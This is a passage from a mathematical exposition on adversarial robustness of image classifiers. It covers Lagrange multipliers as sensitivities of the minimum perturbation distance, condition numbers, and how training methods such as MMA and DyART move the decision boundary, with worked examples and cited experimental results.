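Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives this kind of result by following the solution as the constraint moves. Let δ(t) be the smallest perturbation for the lead t, in the Euclidean norm. The gap at its endpoint is exactly −t, so differentiating with respect to t at t = 0 gives

∇f(x*)·δ′ = −1.

The derivative of ½‖δ(t)‖² is δ*·δ′. Stationarity says that δ* = −η∇f(x*), so

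δ*·δ′ = −η∇f(x*)·δ′ = η.

The derivative of ½R(t)² is also R times the derivative of R(t), so R(t) grows at the rate η/R = μ. This derivation doesn't require working out how the solution changes with t. Lee's formula has a minus sign because it describes loosening a constraint, which lowers the minimum, while a larger lead tightens the constraint.

Lee calls the multiplier a shadow price, a term from economics for the value of one more unit of a limited resource. If we measure perturbations in pixel intensity and gaps in logits, μ is in intensity per logit.

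The derivation assumes that the solution moves smoothly with t. Pacaud (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Nonlinear Programming*, presents a theorem of Fiacco that guarantees this when the active constraints' gradients are linearly independent, every active constraint has a positive multiplier, and the strict second-order condition holds. When the gap is the only constraint, these conditions become that ∇f(x*) is not zero, η is positive, and R times the boundary's curvature towards the input is less than 1 in every tangent direction.

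Norms with kinks need a different argument, which works for any norm if the nearest boundary point is unique and f has a continuous, non-zero gradient there. Adding to δ* a step of size μt in the direction in which the gap falls fastest lowers the gap by t to first order, so R(t) is at most R + μt. Shortening the smallest perturbation for the lead t by μt, without changing its direction, raises the gap by at most t to first order. The shortened perturbation therefore still reaches the boundary and cannot be smaller than R, so R(t) is also at least R + μt, up to terms much smaller than t.

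### A check on the parabola

The earlier example with a curved boundary had f(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂ and x₀ = (0, 0) when κ = 2. With a lead of t, the boundary becomes x₂ = 1 + t − x₁², and the squared distance to it is x₁² + (1 + t − x₁²)². This is smallest at x₁² = ½ + t, where x₂ = ½, so

R(t)² = 0.75 + t.

R(t)²/2 grows at the rate 0.5, which is the value of η found earlier. R(t) therefore grows at the rate 1/(2R), which is 0.577 at t = 0. This rate equals the reciprocal of the gradient's length at the nearest points, where the gradient is (±1.414, −1) and its length is 1.732.

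With only two classes, a lead of t gives the wrong class a softmax probability of 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so we can restate the lead as a level of confidence:

| Lead t | Probability of the wrong class | Exact R(t) | Prediction R + μt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.922 | 0.924 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.32 | 1.44 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 1.72 | 2.14 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.31 | 3.52 |

The prediction is good when the lead is small but far too high when the classifier is confidently wrong. Using η to predict ½R(t)² would be exact in this example, because R(t)² happens to be linear in t. For a linear classifier, the prediction with μ is exact instead.

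We can also compute how the nearest point moves. Differentiating the stationarity condition as well, with H for the second derivatives of f at x*, gives two equations for δ′ and the rate of change η′ of the multiplier:

(I + ηH)δ′ + η′∇f(x*) = 0 and ∇f(x*)·δ′ = −1.

At the right-hand nearest point, (0.707, 0.5), the solution is δ′ = (0.707, 0) and η′ = 0. The point moves horizontally, which agrees with x₂ staying at ½. Pacaud points out that a solver based on Newton's method has already factorised the matrix of this linear system, so solving the system takes little extra computation.

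### Large and small multipliers

If no other constraints are active, μ is the reciprocal of the dual norm of ∇f(x*). A large μ therefore means that the gap changes slowly where the perturbation crosses the boundary.

If the multiplier μ is large, a perturbation that only just changes the class has to grow considerably before the wrong class wins clearly, whereas a slight increase is enough if μ is small. The multiplier also determines how much length a safety margin adds to the solution of a search. Nishad and colleagues require the gap to be at most about −0.0001, which lengthens the solution by about 0.0001μ.

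The other is that small errors in the scores move the boundary a long way. Such errors can come from rounding, for example, which Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, study because low-precision arithmetic saves time and energy. If an error lowers the gap by e near x*, the distance falls by about μe. With μ = 10, an error of 0.01 in the gap moves the boundary by 0.1. (Changing the weights also changes the scores, so the same factor appears in the next section.)

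A large μ does not mean that the input is safe, because μ describes how R would respond to a change in the scores, and only R measures how large a perturbation the decision withstands. For example, with x₀ = 0, a one-pixel classifier with the gap 5(2 − x) has R = 2 and μ = 0.2, while one with the gap 0.1(0.5 − x) has R = 0.5 and μ = 10. The second multiplier is fifty times as large, but a perturbation a quarter of the size changes the second classifier's output.

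### Moving the input

The multiplier also gives the sensitivity of R to the input. If x₀ moves by a small vector h while δ* stays the same, the endpoint moves by h too, and the gap there changes by ∇f(x*)·h. This affects the constraint in the same way as requiring a lead of that amount, so R changes by μ∇f(x*)·h. The gradient of R with respect to the input is therefore

μ∇f(x*).

The gradient of the distance R with respect to the input always has dual norm 1, since μ is one over the dual norm of ∇f(x*). Moving the input by a small distance s therefore changes R by at most s, which happens in the steepest direction. The overall sensitivity of R to the input is the same for every network, and only its distribution over the pixels differs.

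For the ℓ∞ norm, the absolute sensitivities of all the pixels add up to 1, so each one can be read as that pixel's share of the total. In the linear example with f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and x₀ = (3, 4), the multiplier is 1/7 and the sensitivities are 3/7 and 4/7. Raising the first pixel by 0.7 should increase R by 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.3, which matches the actual change from 20/7 to 22.1/7.

If several boundary points are equally near, R has a kink. Pacaud gives a result of Danskin for problems in which only the objective depends on the parameter, as it does here if we treat x as the unknown and x₀ as the parameter. For a move in a given direction, each minimiser gives a rate of change, and the minimum changes at the lowest of these rates. The parabola has two nearest points, and their rates for a move along the first axis are −0.816 and +0.816. The lowest rate is −0.816 whether the input moves left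 or right, so R falls either way. At this rate, moving the input to (0.1, 0) should reduce the distance from 0.866 to 0.784, which matches the exact value to three decimals.

The direction of the smallest perturbation can be much more sensitive to changes in the input than its size is. Differentiating the stationarity condition with respect to x₀ shows that, if the input moves along a principal direction of the boundary with curvature k, the nearest boundary point moves 1/(1 − Rk) times as far. On a flat boundary the factor is 1. For the input (0.1, 0) inside the unit circle, R = 0.9 and k = 1, so the factor is 10. Moving that input up by 0.01 moves its nearest point by about 0.1 but changes R by only 0.0005. Two nearly identical images can therefore have similar distances to the boundary but quite different smallest perturbations.

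### Rival classes and pixel limits

When a problem has several constraints, each multiplier gives the rate for tightening its own constraint while the others stay fixed. In the targeted example, the classifier's output had to change from "cat" to "fox" without "dog" winning. The solution was (2, 1), with multipliers of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". If "fox" must beat "cat" by t, x₁ has to reach 2 + t, and half the squared distance grows at the rate 2. If it must beat "dog" by t, x₂ has to reach 1 + t, and the rate is 1. A small lead over "cat" therefore adds twice as much to half the squared distance as the same lead over "dog". Requiring both leads gives a rate of 3, the sum of the two, and dividing by R = √5 gives a rate of 1.34 for the distance itself. If a class already scores below the target at x*, requiring a small lead over it doesn't change the minimum distance, so its multiplier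 is zero.

Pixel limits work the same way. In the linear example, the limit x₂ ≥ 2 had the multiplier β₂ = 10/3. Raising the limit to 2 + s forces x₁ down to −1 − 4s/3, so the perturbation becomes (−4 − 4s/3, −2 + s). Half its squared length grows at the rate 16/3 − 2 = 10/3. Lowering the limit to 1.9 should reduce R by 0.075, and the exact reduction is 0.072.

The limit also makes R grow faster with the lead. The ratio η/R is 0.298 with the limit and 0.2 without it, because only the first pixel can still change. With the limit, μ is still the rate at which R grows with the lead, but it no longer equals one over the length of the gradient. The formula μ∇f(x*) for the sensitivity to the input also needs a correction for the limit. In the Euclidean norm, −δ*/R is simpler to use and is correct with or without fixed pixel limits if the nearest point is unique.

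### The fixed-budget problem and other conventions

If the fixed-budget problem has the budget ε = R, the lowest gap it can reach is zero, so δ* solves this problem too. Writing ν for the multiplier of the budget, the stationarity condition is

−∇f(x*) = νv for some v in ∂‖δ*‖.

Every such v has dual norm 1, so ν is the dual norm of ∇f(x*), and

ν = 1/μ.

R(t) is the distance needed for a lead of t, and v(ε) is the lowest gap within a budget of ε, so v(R(t)) = −t. The slope of v at R(t) is therefore the negative reciprocal of the slope of R at t. On the parabola, v(ε) = 0.75 − ε² for budgets of at least ½. Its slope at ε = 0.866, where the classes tie, is −1.732, and μ is 1/1.732. At another budget, ν is the reciprocal of the slope of R at the lead −v(ε), not of μ, which is the slope at a tie.

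Published multipliers are hard to compare because authors pose the problem differently. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use the letter η for both problems. In what they call the certificate problem, they minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x), and their η is the one used here. In the attack problem, they minimise f(x) + (η/2)(‖x − x₀‖² − ρ²), where ρ is the budget. Their second η is the reciprocal of the first when ρ = R. For the Euclidean norm, the common conventions are:

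| Problem | Multiplier at the solution | Value on the parabola |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f ≤ 0 | μ | 0.577 |
| Minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to f ≤ 0 | η = Rμ | 0.5 |
| Minimise ‖δ‖² subject to f ≤ 0 | 2η | 1 |
| Minimise f subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ R | 1/μ | 1.732 |
| Minimise f subject to ½‖δ‖² ≤ ½R² | 1/η | 2 |
| Minimise f subject to ‖δ‖² ≤ R² | 1/(2η) | 1 |

The multiplier's sign can also depend on how the constraint is written. Godfrey and colleagues require the score to equal zero rather than be at most zero. The multiplier of an equality constraint can have either sign, so they take its absolute value, which is μ. A reported multiplier is therefore of little use without the optimization problem it comes from.

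### Comparing networks

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant c changes no decision but divides both μ and η by c. One network's multiplier can therefore be ten times another's simply because its logits are a tenth the size. The logit gap at the input also depends on this scaling, but it grows with c. Xu and colleagues warn that a larger logit gap need not mean a larger distance, and they criticise training methods that use the gap as a substitute for distance.

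The product μf(x₀) avoids the difficulty because the constant cancels. For a linear classifier it equals R, by the formula R = f(x₀)/‖w‖_*. For other classifiers, comparing the two shows how the slope of the gap changes on the way to the boundary:

R / (μf(x₀)) = ‖∇f(x*)‖_* / (f(x₀)/R).

The numerator on the right is the slope of the gap along δ* at the boundary, and the denominator is the average slope along the straight line from x₀ to x*. On the parabola, f(x₀) is 1 and μf(x₀) is 0.577, so the ratio is 0.866/0.577 = 1.5, and the gap falls slowly near the input and faster at the boundary. For the ellipse f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 8 with x₀ = (3, 3), the gap is 37, μ is 0.112 and R is 2.24. The ratio is then 0.54, and the gap falls steeply at first and more slowly near the boundary.

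Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't change the ratio, but other ways of rescaling them can. In the earlier two-class example, the logit gap f(x₀) is 20; let μ be its multiplier. If the gap is instead defined as the probability of the correct class minus ½, the multiplier becomes 4μ and f(x₀) falls to almost exactly ½, so their product falls from 20μ to about 2μ. Comparisons between networks therefore make sense only if they use the same kind of score, preferably logits.

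### When the multiplier misleads

A multiplier belongs to one KKT point, which may not be the nearest boundary point. Lee warns of this for non-convex problems in general. At the parabola's KKT point (0, 1), which is not a minimiser, μ is 1, so a search that stopped there would overestimate the rate of growth by 73%.

Even at the true nearest point, the rate holds only while that point remains nearest. Let x₀ = (0, 0), and suppose two rival classes have the gaps

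f₁ = 10(2 − x₁) and f₂ = 0.1(2.1 − x₂).

The nearest rival is at a distance of 2, with μ = 0.1. The second is at 2.1, and its gap is much flatter, with μ = 10. If an error lowers both gaps by 0.1, the first rival's multiplier predicts a distance of 1.99, but the second rival's boundary moves to 1.1, which becomes the true distance. This failure matters for safety because a small multiplier at the nearest point can make errors in the scores look harmless when they aren't. Computing the distance and the multiplier for every rival class would expose this case, but a second piece of one rival's boundary could cause the same problem.

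If the two rivals are equally near, R(t) has a kink at t = 0. As the required lead rises above zero, the distance grows at the smaller of the two rates, because the rival with that rate becomes the nearest. If the required lead falls below zero, the distance shrinks at the larger rate.

Multipliers are also not always unique. In the example where "fox" is the target, we can add a fourth class, "wolf", with the logit ½x₁ − 1. "Fox" scores at least as high as "wolf" only if x₁ ≥ 2, which is the same requirement that "cat" already imposes, so the solution is still (2, 1). But the multipliers for "cat" and "wolf" can now be any non-negative numbers with λ_cat + ½λ_wolf = 2, so λ_cat can be anything from 0 to 2. Half the squared distance rises at the rate 2 if "fox" must lead "cat", but changes at the rate 0 if "fox" may fall slightly behind "cat", because "wolf" still requires x₁ ≥ 2.

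Pacaud gives a general formula by Hogan for convex problems in which some point satisfies every inequality strictly. For each solution, we find the highest rate that any multiplier gives in the direction of the change, and then we take the lowest of these rates across the solutions. Pacaud also notes that the set of multipliers is bounded exactly when the Mangasarian–Fromovitz qualification holds. The earlier example with a single feasible point violates it, and there η could be any number from 4/3 upwards. It has no upper bound because no allowed perturbation achieves any lead at all. If a solver returns only one multiplier, we can't tell from it whether there are others or whether the set is unbounded.

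A change in the active constraints has a milder effect. Suppose we add the limit x₂ ≥ 0 to the linear example. The smallest perturbation first touches this limit at a lead of t = 5. The rate for half the squared distance is (20 + t)/25 up to that point and (4 + t)/9 after it. Both equal 1 at t = 5, so the distance has no kink, but the rate starts to rise almost three times as fast. Fiacco's theorem requires active limits to have positive multipliers, so it does not apply at t = 5, where the multiplier is zero. Pacaud considers this requirement unlikely to hold in practice. Without it, a slightly stronger second-order condition still guarantees that the solution and its multipliers have rates of change, but these rates can differ depending on whether t increases or decreases.

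ReLU networks combine both kinds of behaviour. While the nearest point stays on one flat piece of the boundary and moves within one linear region, the gap is affine and R(t) is exactly linear in t. The rate can change when the point reaches another region. If the point starts on a kink, μ has to come from the Clarke stationarity condition. In the earlier wedge example, with x₀ = (0, 1), the tip moves from (2, 0) to (2 + t, 0). Half its squared distance from x₀ grows at rate 2 at t = 0, which matches the earlier value of η. Dividing by the distance √5 gives μ = 2/√5 ≈ 0.894. The gradients on both sides of the kink have length √2, so inverting either length would give about 0.707 instead.

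If the gradient is zero at the boundary point, the smallest perturbation has no finite rate of change with respect to the required lead. For f(x) = (2 − x)³ and x₀ = 0, a lead of t requires a perturbation of 2 + t^(1/3), so a lead of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the distance. For f(x) = (x − 1)²(3 − x) and the same x₀, requiring any positive lead increases the distance from 1 to more than 3.

### Backward error and condition numbers

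The minimum-norm problem resembles a long-standing problem in numerical analysis. When an algorithm returns an inexact answer, numerical analysts look for the smallest change to the input that would make that answer exact. The size of this change is the backward error, and the error in the answer is the forward error. In 2021, *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis* extended the idea to deep networks. For a classifier, the "inexact answer" is any set of scores in which another class scores at least as high as the originally predicted class, so R is the smallest backward error over all such sets.

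A condition number links the two errors. It measures how much the output can change relative to a small change in the input, and Beuzeville and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb:

forward error ≤ condition number × backward error,

to first order, with approximate equality possible. The multiplier fits into this rule if we use absolute instead of relative changes. The gap has to change by f(x₀), the backward error is R, and the dual norm of ∇f(x*), which is 1/μ, is the condition number of the gap at the boundary. The rule then reads f(x₀) ≤ R/μ. Linear classifiers satisfy it with equality, and the parabola satisfies it with 1 ≤ 1.5. The ellipse violates it, since 37 is greater than 20, because the gradient changes too much between x₀ and x* for a first-order rule.

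When μ is large, the gap is flat, so changing the pixels hardly changes the scores. The gap is therefore well-conditioned as a function of the input, but the position of the boundary is ill-conditioned as a function of the scores, because a small change in the scores moves it a long way. For the same reason, the roots of an equation are hard to locate accurately where the graph crosses zero at a shallow angle.

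Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, tested whether condition numbers indicate which images are vulnerable. Let F(x) be the vector of scores and A its matrix of first derivatives at x. They use two condition numbers, written here with C because their own symbol is μ:

C₂(x) = ‖A‖₂‖x‖₂ / ‖F(x)‖₂,

C_∞(x) = ‖ |A| |x| ‖_∞ / ‖F(x)‖_∞.

‖A‖₂ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector, and |A| and |x| are the entrywise absolute values of A and x. C₂ applies to perturbations measured by their Euclidean length relative to the image's. C_∞ applies to perturbations that change each pixel by at most a given percentage of its own value. On a handwritten digit whose black background is stored as zeros, these perturbations change only the ink.

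The second kind of perturbation solves an ℓ∞ problem whose unknowns are the relative changes of the pixels. The dual norm of the gradient becomes Σ|x_i g_i|, and each entry of |A||x| is the same sum for a single score. By the earlier ℓ∞ condition, every ink pixel that affects the gap to first order must change by the same percentage unless it reaches a pixel limit. Beerens and Higham observed this effect when their attack of this type turned large areas of ink grey. They preferred a version that minimises the Euclidean norm and also leaves the background unchanged, because its changes were harder to notice.

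Beerens and Higham compared the condition numbers with the sizes of the perturbations their attacks found, using 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images and a network with one hidden layer. The correlation between C₂ and the relative Euclidean size was −0.52. For C_∞ and the two ink attacks, it was −0.33 and −0.34. Images with larger condition numbers tended to need smaller perturbations, but the linear relationship explains only about 27% of the variance in the first case and 11% or 12% in the others. Beerens and Higham suggest that the ink attacks fit less well because their perturbations are larger, which makes the linear approximation less accurate.

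Another likely reason is that the condition numbers leave out the logit gap. The gradient of the gap to one rival class is at most √2‖A‖₂ long, so the linear estimate of the distance, relative to the length of the image, satisfies

(linear estimate) / ‖x₀‖₂ ≥ f(x₀) / (√2 ‖F(x₀)‖₂ C₂(x₀)).

An image with a large condition number C₂ can still be far from the boundary if its gap is large compared with its logits. C₂ also depends on the steepest change in any combination of logits, including combinations that don't affect the gap. Adding the same constant to every logit changes ‖F(x)‖₂, and therefore C₂, but doesn't change the decision, the gap or the multiplier.

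Both condition numbers need only the derivatives at x₀, while computing μ requires finding x* first. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) uses this advantage during training. It defines a local condition number as the largest relative change in the output over all perturbations of a given relative size, divided by that size. It proposes making the network more robust by reducing the network's condition number. Beuzeville and colleagues likewise expect well-conditioned networks to be more robust. The correlations support this as a tendency across images, but they are too weak for a condition number to be used in place of the distance for any particular image.

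## How does the smallest perturbation change as the network's weights change?

Training changes a network's weights θ, which moves the decision boundary and changes its distance R from each input. Writing f(x, θ) for the gap, the gradient of R with respect to the weights is

∇_θR = μ∇_θf(x*, θ).

To first order, changing the weights affects R only by changing the logit gap at the nearest boundary point, and μ converts the change in that gap from logits into distance.

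### Deriving the gradient

Suppose the weights change smoothly over time, and let a prime denote a rate of change. The nearest boundary point x* moves as well, but the gap there stays at zero, so

∇ₓf·x*′ + ∇_θf·θ′ = 0.

This is the moving-boundary equation. If the norm has a gradient v at δ*, then R changes at the rate v·x*′. Stationarity says that v = −μ∇ₓf, so

R′ = −μ∇ₓf·x*′ = μ∇_θf·θ′.

This holds whichever way the weights move, which gives the formula above.

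The velocity x*′, which would require second derivatives to compute, no longer appears. In the Euclidean norm, this is because the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so sliding x* along the boundary does not change its distance from x₀ to first order. Only the movement of x* perpendicular to the boundary matters, and the moving-boundary equation determines that movement.

In the parabola example, f(x) = 1 − (κ/2)x₁² − x₂ with x₀ = (0, 0), we can treat κ as a weight. At κ = 1 the nearest point is (0, 1). At κ = 1.01 there are two nearest points, with x₁ = ±0.14, but R falls only from 1 to 0.99995. The formula gives no first-order change in R at κ = 1, because the derivative of f with respect to κ is −x₁²/2, which is zero at (0, 1). At κ = 2 it gives a rate of decrease of 0.577 × 0.25 = 0.144, which matches the exact rate.

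The earlier argument about leads gives the same formula for norms with kinks, under the same conditions. It applies because a weight change that raises the gap near x* by a small amount s has the same effect as requiring a lead of s. The formula also stays the same when pixel limits are active.

### A check on the linear classifier

For f(x) = w·x + b and the Euclidean norm, R = (w·x₀ + b)/‖w‖. Differentiating this directly gives

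∇_wR = x₀/‖w‖ − f(x₀)w/‖w‖³ = x*/‖w‖ and ∂R/∂b = 1/‖w‖.

The general formula gives the same result, since μ = 1/‖w‖, ∇_wf(x*) = x* and ∂f/∂b = 1. In the earlier example, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x* = (0.6, 0.8), the gradient of R is (0.12, 0.16) with respect to w and 0.2 with respect to b. To first order, raising the first weight by 0.1 increases R by 0.012. The exact increase is 0.0114.

If we instead raise w and b together by 10%, the gap at x₀ rises from 20 to 22, but the boundary does not move. The formula gives 0.12 × 0.3 + 0.16 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0, so the size of the smallest perturbation does not change. From the gradient of the gap at x₀, we would wrongly conclude that it had grown, which matters for one of the training methods below.

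### Training that increases the distance

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use this gradient to train networks. They take −f as the loss and show that lowering it at the smallest successful perturbation, with a suitable step size, increases R. Their formula for the gradient assumes that δ* is unique, that the norm and the loss have continuous second derivatives nearby, and that the matrix of the linearised KKT system is invertible. A non-zero gradient and the strict second-order test guarantee that the matrix is invertible. The printed formula lacks a minus sign. For the linear classifier, raising b increases R, but the printed formula predicts a decrease. Their algorithm uses the correct direction.

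ReLU networks lack the second derivatives, so Ding and colleagues give a weaker result for them, which still requires a unique δ*. Danskin's theorem applies to the fixed-budget problem with ε = R, where the weights appear only in the objective, but not directly to the minimum-norm problem, where they appear in the constraint. In the fixed-budget problem, δ* is the only perturbation within the budget that brings the gap to zero. A small weight change that raises the gap at δ* to first order therefore raises the lowest gap within the budget above zero, so R must increase.

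Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training increases the distance from each correctly classified input to the decision boundary, up to a chosen maximum. For misclassified inputs, it minimises an ordinary classification loss. To make training more stable, it replaces the highest rival logit with the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all rival logits. This smooth substitute is never smaller than the highest rival logit, so its boundary is at least as close to the input as the true boundary.

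MMA then minimises cross-entropy at the nearest point on the smooth boundary. For every input, the cross-entropy gradient at that point is exactly minus half the gradient of the smooth gap. The update therefore omits μ and weights inputs equally whether the gap at their boundary point is steep or flat, so it does not follow the gradient of the total distance.

Standard adversarial training instead uses one budget ε for all inputs and tries to raise v(ε), the lowest gap within that budget. Ding and colleagues prove that a successful step cannot reduce R if ε = R. If ε is smaller than R, the step raises a lower bound on R. If ε is larger, the step raises the distance needed for another class to lead by some positive amount. That distance is only an upper bound on R, so R may still fall.

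They tested this on CIFAR-10 by tracking the Euclidean distances of 500 training images. After standard training with ε = 2.5, 37.8% of the distances were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a maximum of 3. In the ℓ∞ norm, they measured accuracy under many runs of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on the fixed-budget problem:

| Training method | Unperturbed accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
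|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Fixed budget 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Budget growing from 0 to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| MMA, maximum 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |

Training with a fixed perturbation budget of 24/255 failed almost completely, but increasing the budget gradually made training work. This fits the theorem, because a small initial budget is less likely to exceed the inputs' distances to the decision boundary.

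The comparison at 8/255 did not hold under stronger attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which counts an input as robust only if four different attacks all fail. AutoAttack lowered the MMA network's accuracy from 47.18% to 41.44%, below the 44.04% of a standard adversarially trained network.

### The speed of the boundary

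Xu and colleagues call R′ the speed of the boundary relative to an input, which is positive when the boundary is moving away. They prove the formula for every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞, which the smooth version of MMA's result does not cover. In ℓ∞, all the pixels that set the norm must change at the same rate, so the moving-boundary equation gives that rate directly.

They used the formula to examine adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. One starting network had ordinary training, with 85% accuracy on unperturbed images and 0% under attack. The other had some adversarial training, with accuracies of 75% and 42%. They took one training step on a batch of images, then computed each correctly classified image's distance to the boundary and the boundary's speed relative to it. Among the images closer than 8/255 to the boundary, 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the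 second had negative speeds, meaning the boundary was moving towards them even though the step used them as training data.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between images, since moving the boundary away from one image can move it towards another. But the affected images also have distances smaller than the training budget, so by the theorem of Ding and colleagues, a step could reduce their distances even without any conflict. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. It also does not show that adversarial training fails overall, since most of the speeds were positive and Paiton and colleagues find that adversarial training increases distances to the boundary.

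To reduce the conflicts, Xu and colleagues developed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART). It adds a cost h(R) to the usual cross-entropy loss for each correctly classified image:

h(R) = (1/α)exp(−αR) if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The gradient of h(R) with respect to θ is h′(R)μ∇_θf(x*, θ), so DyART keeps the factor μ. It also uses a smooth boundary to save computation, and finds points on that boundary with 20 iterations of an adapted version of FAB. The method needs correctly classified images, so it starts with ten epochs of ordinary training. A later section covers the checks on the computed boundary points.

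The exponential is meant to prioritize images with small distances. With the CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, it does so only weakly, because the slope of h varies only from −1 at R = 0 to −0.83 at the cut-off. Most of the selectivity must come from the cut-off, which excludes distant images. DyART nevertheless reduced the share of negative speeds from 29.2% to 15.3% among images closer than 4/255 in the ordinarily trained network.

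The gains in accuracy were smaller. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and AutoAttack at 8/255, DyART reached 54.69%, compared with 53.20% for standard adversarial training and 44.02% for MMA. TRADES, a method that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, reached 54.28%. It was slightly better than DyART at 12/255 and 16/255, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was 82.92%, compared with 85.55% for DyART. On Tiny-ImageNet, DyART was the best of four methods at all five budgets.

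### Which part of the method matters?

*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares DyART with an older method by Elsayed and colleagues, adding DyART's components to the older method in several combinations. The older method estimates R as f(x₀) divided by the dual norm of ∇ₓf(x₀), and treats the denominator as a constant when it updates the weights. It therefore uses the weight gradient at x₀ instead of at x*. In the linear example, with the denominator held constant, the 10% increase in all the weights would appear to raise R by 0.4, although the boundary does not move.

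Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and tested it at 8/255. DyART reached 33.24% accuracy under AutoAttack, while no variant of the older method exceeded 0.13%. One variant had scored 49.26% against a single attack based on cross-entropy. Inflated logits would explain the difference, since they make the cross-entropy gradient almost vanish without moving the boundary. Measuring the distance more accurately with FAB did not help either, and Brooks and colleagues conclude that an accurate gradient of the distance matters more than an accurate distance.

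That conclusion is plausible but was reached by elimination, because no variant combined all of DyART's other components without its gradient. Using the gradient also doesn't guarantee robustness. A DyART network trained with different settings and selected for its accuracy on unperturbed images had an accuracy of only 0.01% under AutoAttack. The robust DyART network gave up some accuracy on unperturbed images, reaching 72.81% compared with 89.24% for ordinary training.

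The improvement that Brooks and colleagues report seems to come from the exponential cost's larger weighting in the loss, although they also credit the cost itself. With a weighting of 25, the same as for the older cost, the exponential cost scored 26.78% against the single attack, slightly below the 27.64% without it. The score rose to 49.26% only when they increased the weighting to 1,000, a value they did not try with the older cost.

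### Does the worst perturbation vary smoothly?

In the fixed-budget problem, the gradient of the worst loss with respect to the weights depends on the worst perturbation. If that perturbation jumps when the weights change slightly, the gradient can jump too, which makes gradient descent less stable. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) study when this happens in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*. Their results concern a general loss, but we can state them for the gap by taking −f as the loss.

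Suppose the worst perturbation δ has the largest allowed Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖ = ε, and let ν be the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint. Kanai and colleagues apply the implicit function theorem to the stationarity condition and the constraint together. The perturbation varies smoothly with the weights, at least locally, if the matrix of second derivatives of the Lagrangian with respect to δ and ν is invertible. The multiplier appears in this matrix because it scales the curvature of the sphere ‖δ‖ = ε.

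To see its effect, take a principal direction tangent to the sphere in which the second derivative of f is h. If a weight change alters the gradient of f in that direction by a small amount a, stationarity requires the perturbation to move by

−a / (h + ν/ε).

A large multiplier therefore keeps the perturbation from changing much with the weights, even where h is somewhat negative. As h + ν/ε approaches zero, the perturbation changes increasingly fast with the weights, and smoothness fails. At ε = R, ν/ε equals 1/η, so this is the same condition as in the earlier second-order test.

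For a linear classifier, h = 0 and ν = ‖w‖, so the perturbation moves by at most about ε/‖w‖ per unit of weight change. Kanai and colleagues prove this bound for weights that stay away from zero. If the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the budget, ν is zero, and the perturbation changes smoothly with the weights only if f curves upwards in every direction.

The results also suggest that flattening the loss in the input space, a common way to seek robustness, can make the worst perturbation more sensitive to the weights. This is because flattening reduces the second derivatives and usually ν as well. Kanai and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may explain why adversarial training is harder than ordinary training.

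In the ℓ∞ norm, the worst perturbation of size ε for a linear classifier with weights w is −ε sign(w). It stays the same until a weight changes sign, when the perturbation to the corresponding pixel jumps by 2ε. Kanai and colleagues have no general smoothness result for ℓ∞ because the norm is not twice differentiable. Instead, they use an existing method, EntropySGD, to smooth the training loss by averaging over nearby weights. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.2%.

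### When the nearest point jumps

Let x₀ = (0, 0), and suppose two rival classes share one weight θ:

f₁ = 2 + θ − x₁ and f₂ = 2 − θ − x₂.

The distance to the nearest boundary is R = 2 − |θ|. At θ = 0, both boundaries are equally near. The formula gives a rate of change for R of +1 at the first nearest point and −1 at the second, but R falls whether θ increases or decreases from 0. As θ passes through 0, x* jumps a distance of 2.83 from one boundary to the other, while R is continuous but has a kink.

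The same problem affects standard adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses Danskin's theorem to argue that stepping against the loss gradient at a worst perturbation reduces the worst loss. The proof shows that the worst loss rises along the gradient, but it can also rise in the opposite direction if another perturbation gives the same worst loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues give a counterexample that holds for every learning rate in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). Their corrected direction improved robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. PGD training still worked better for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, a result they say current theory cannot explain.

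Exact ties are rare in the Euclidean norm, but near-ties cause the same problem because a training step has finite length. If we change f₂ to 2.01 − θ − x₂, the nearest point at θ = 0 is unique and the formula correctly gives a derivative of +1. Yet raising θ by 0.1 reduces R from 2 to 1.91, because the second boundary becomes nearest.

A search may also return a boundary point that is only locally nearest. Xu and colleagues point out that the speed formula still holds there but describes the distance to that part of the boundary, a distance that can grow while R shrinks. Liang and colleagues similarly warn that in the fixed-budget problem, a poor solution for the perturbation can make the weight update misleading.

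### When a local minimiser disappears

Take x₀ = 0 and the earlier one-pixel gap with a weight added:

f(x, θ) = (x − 1)²(3 − x) + θ.

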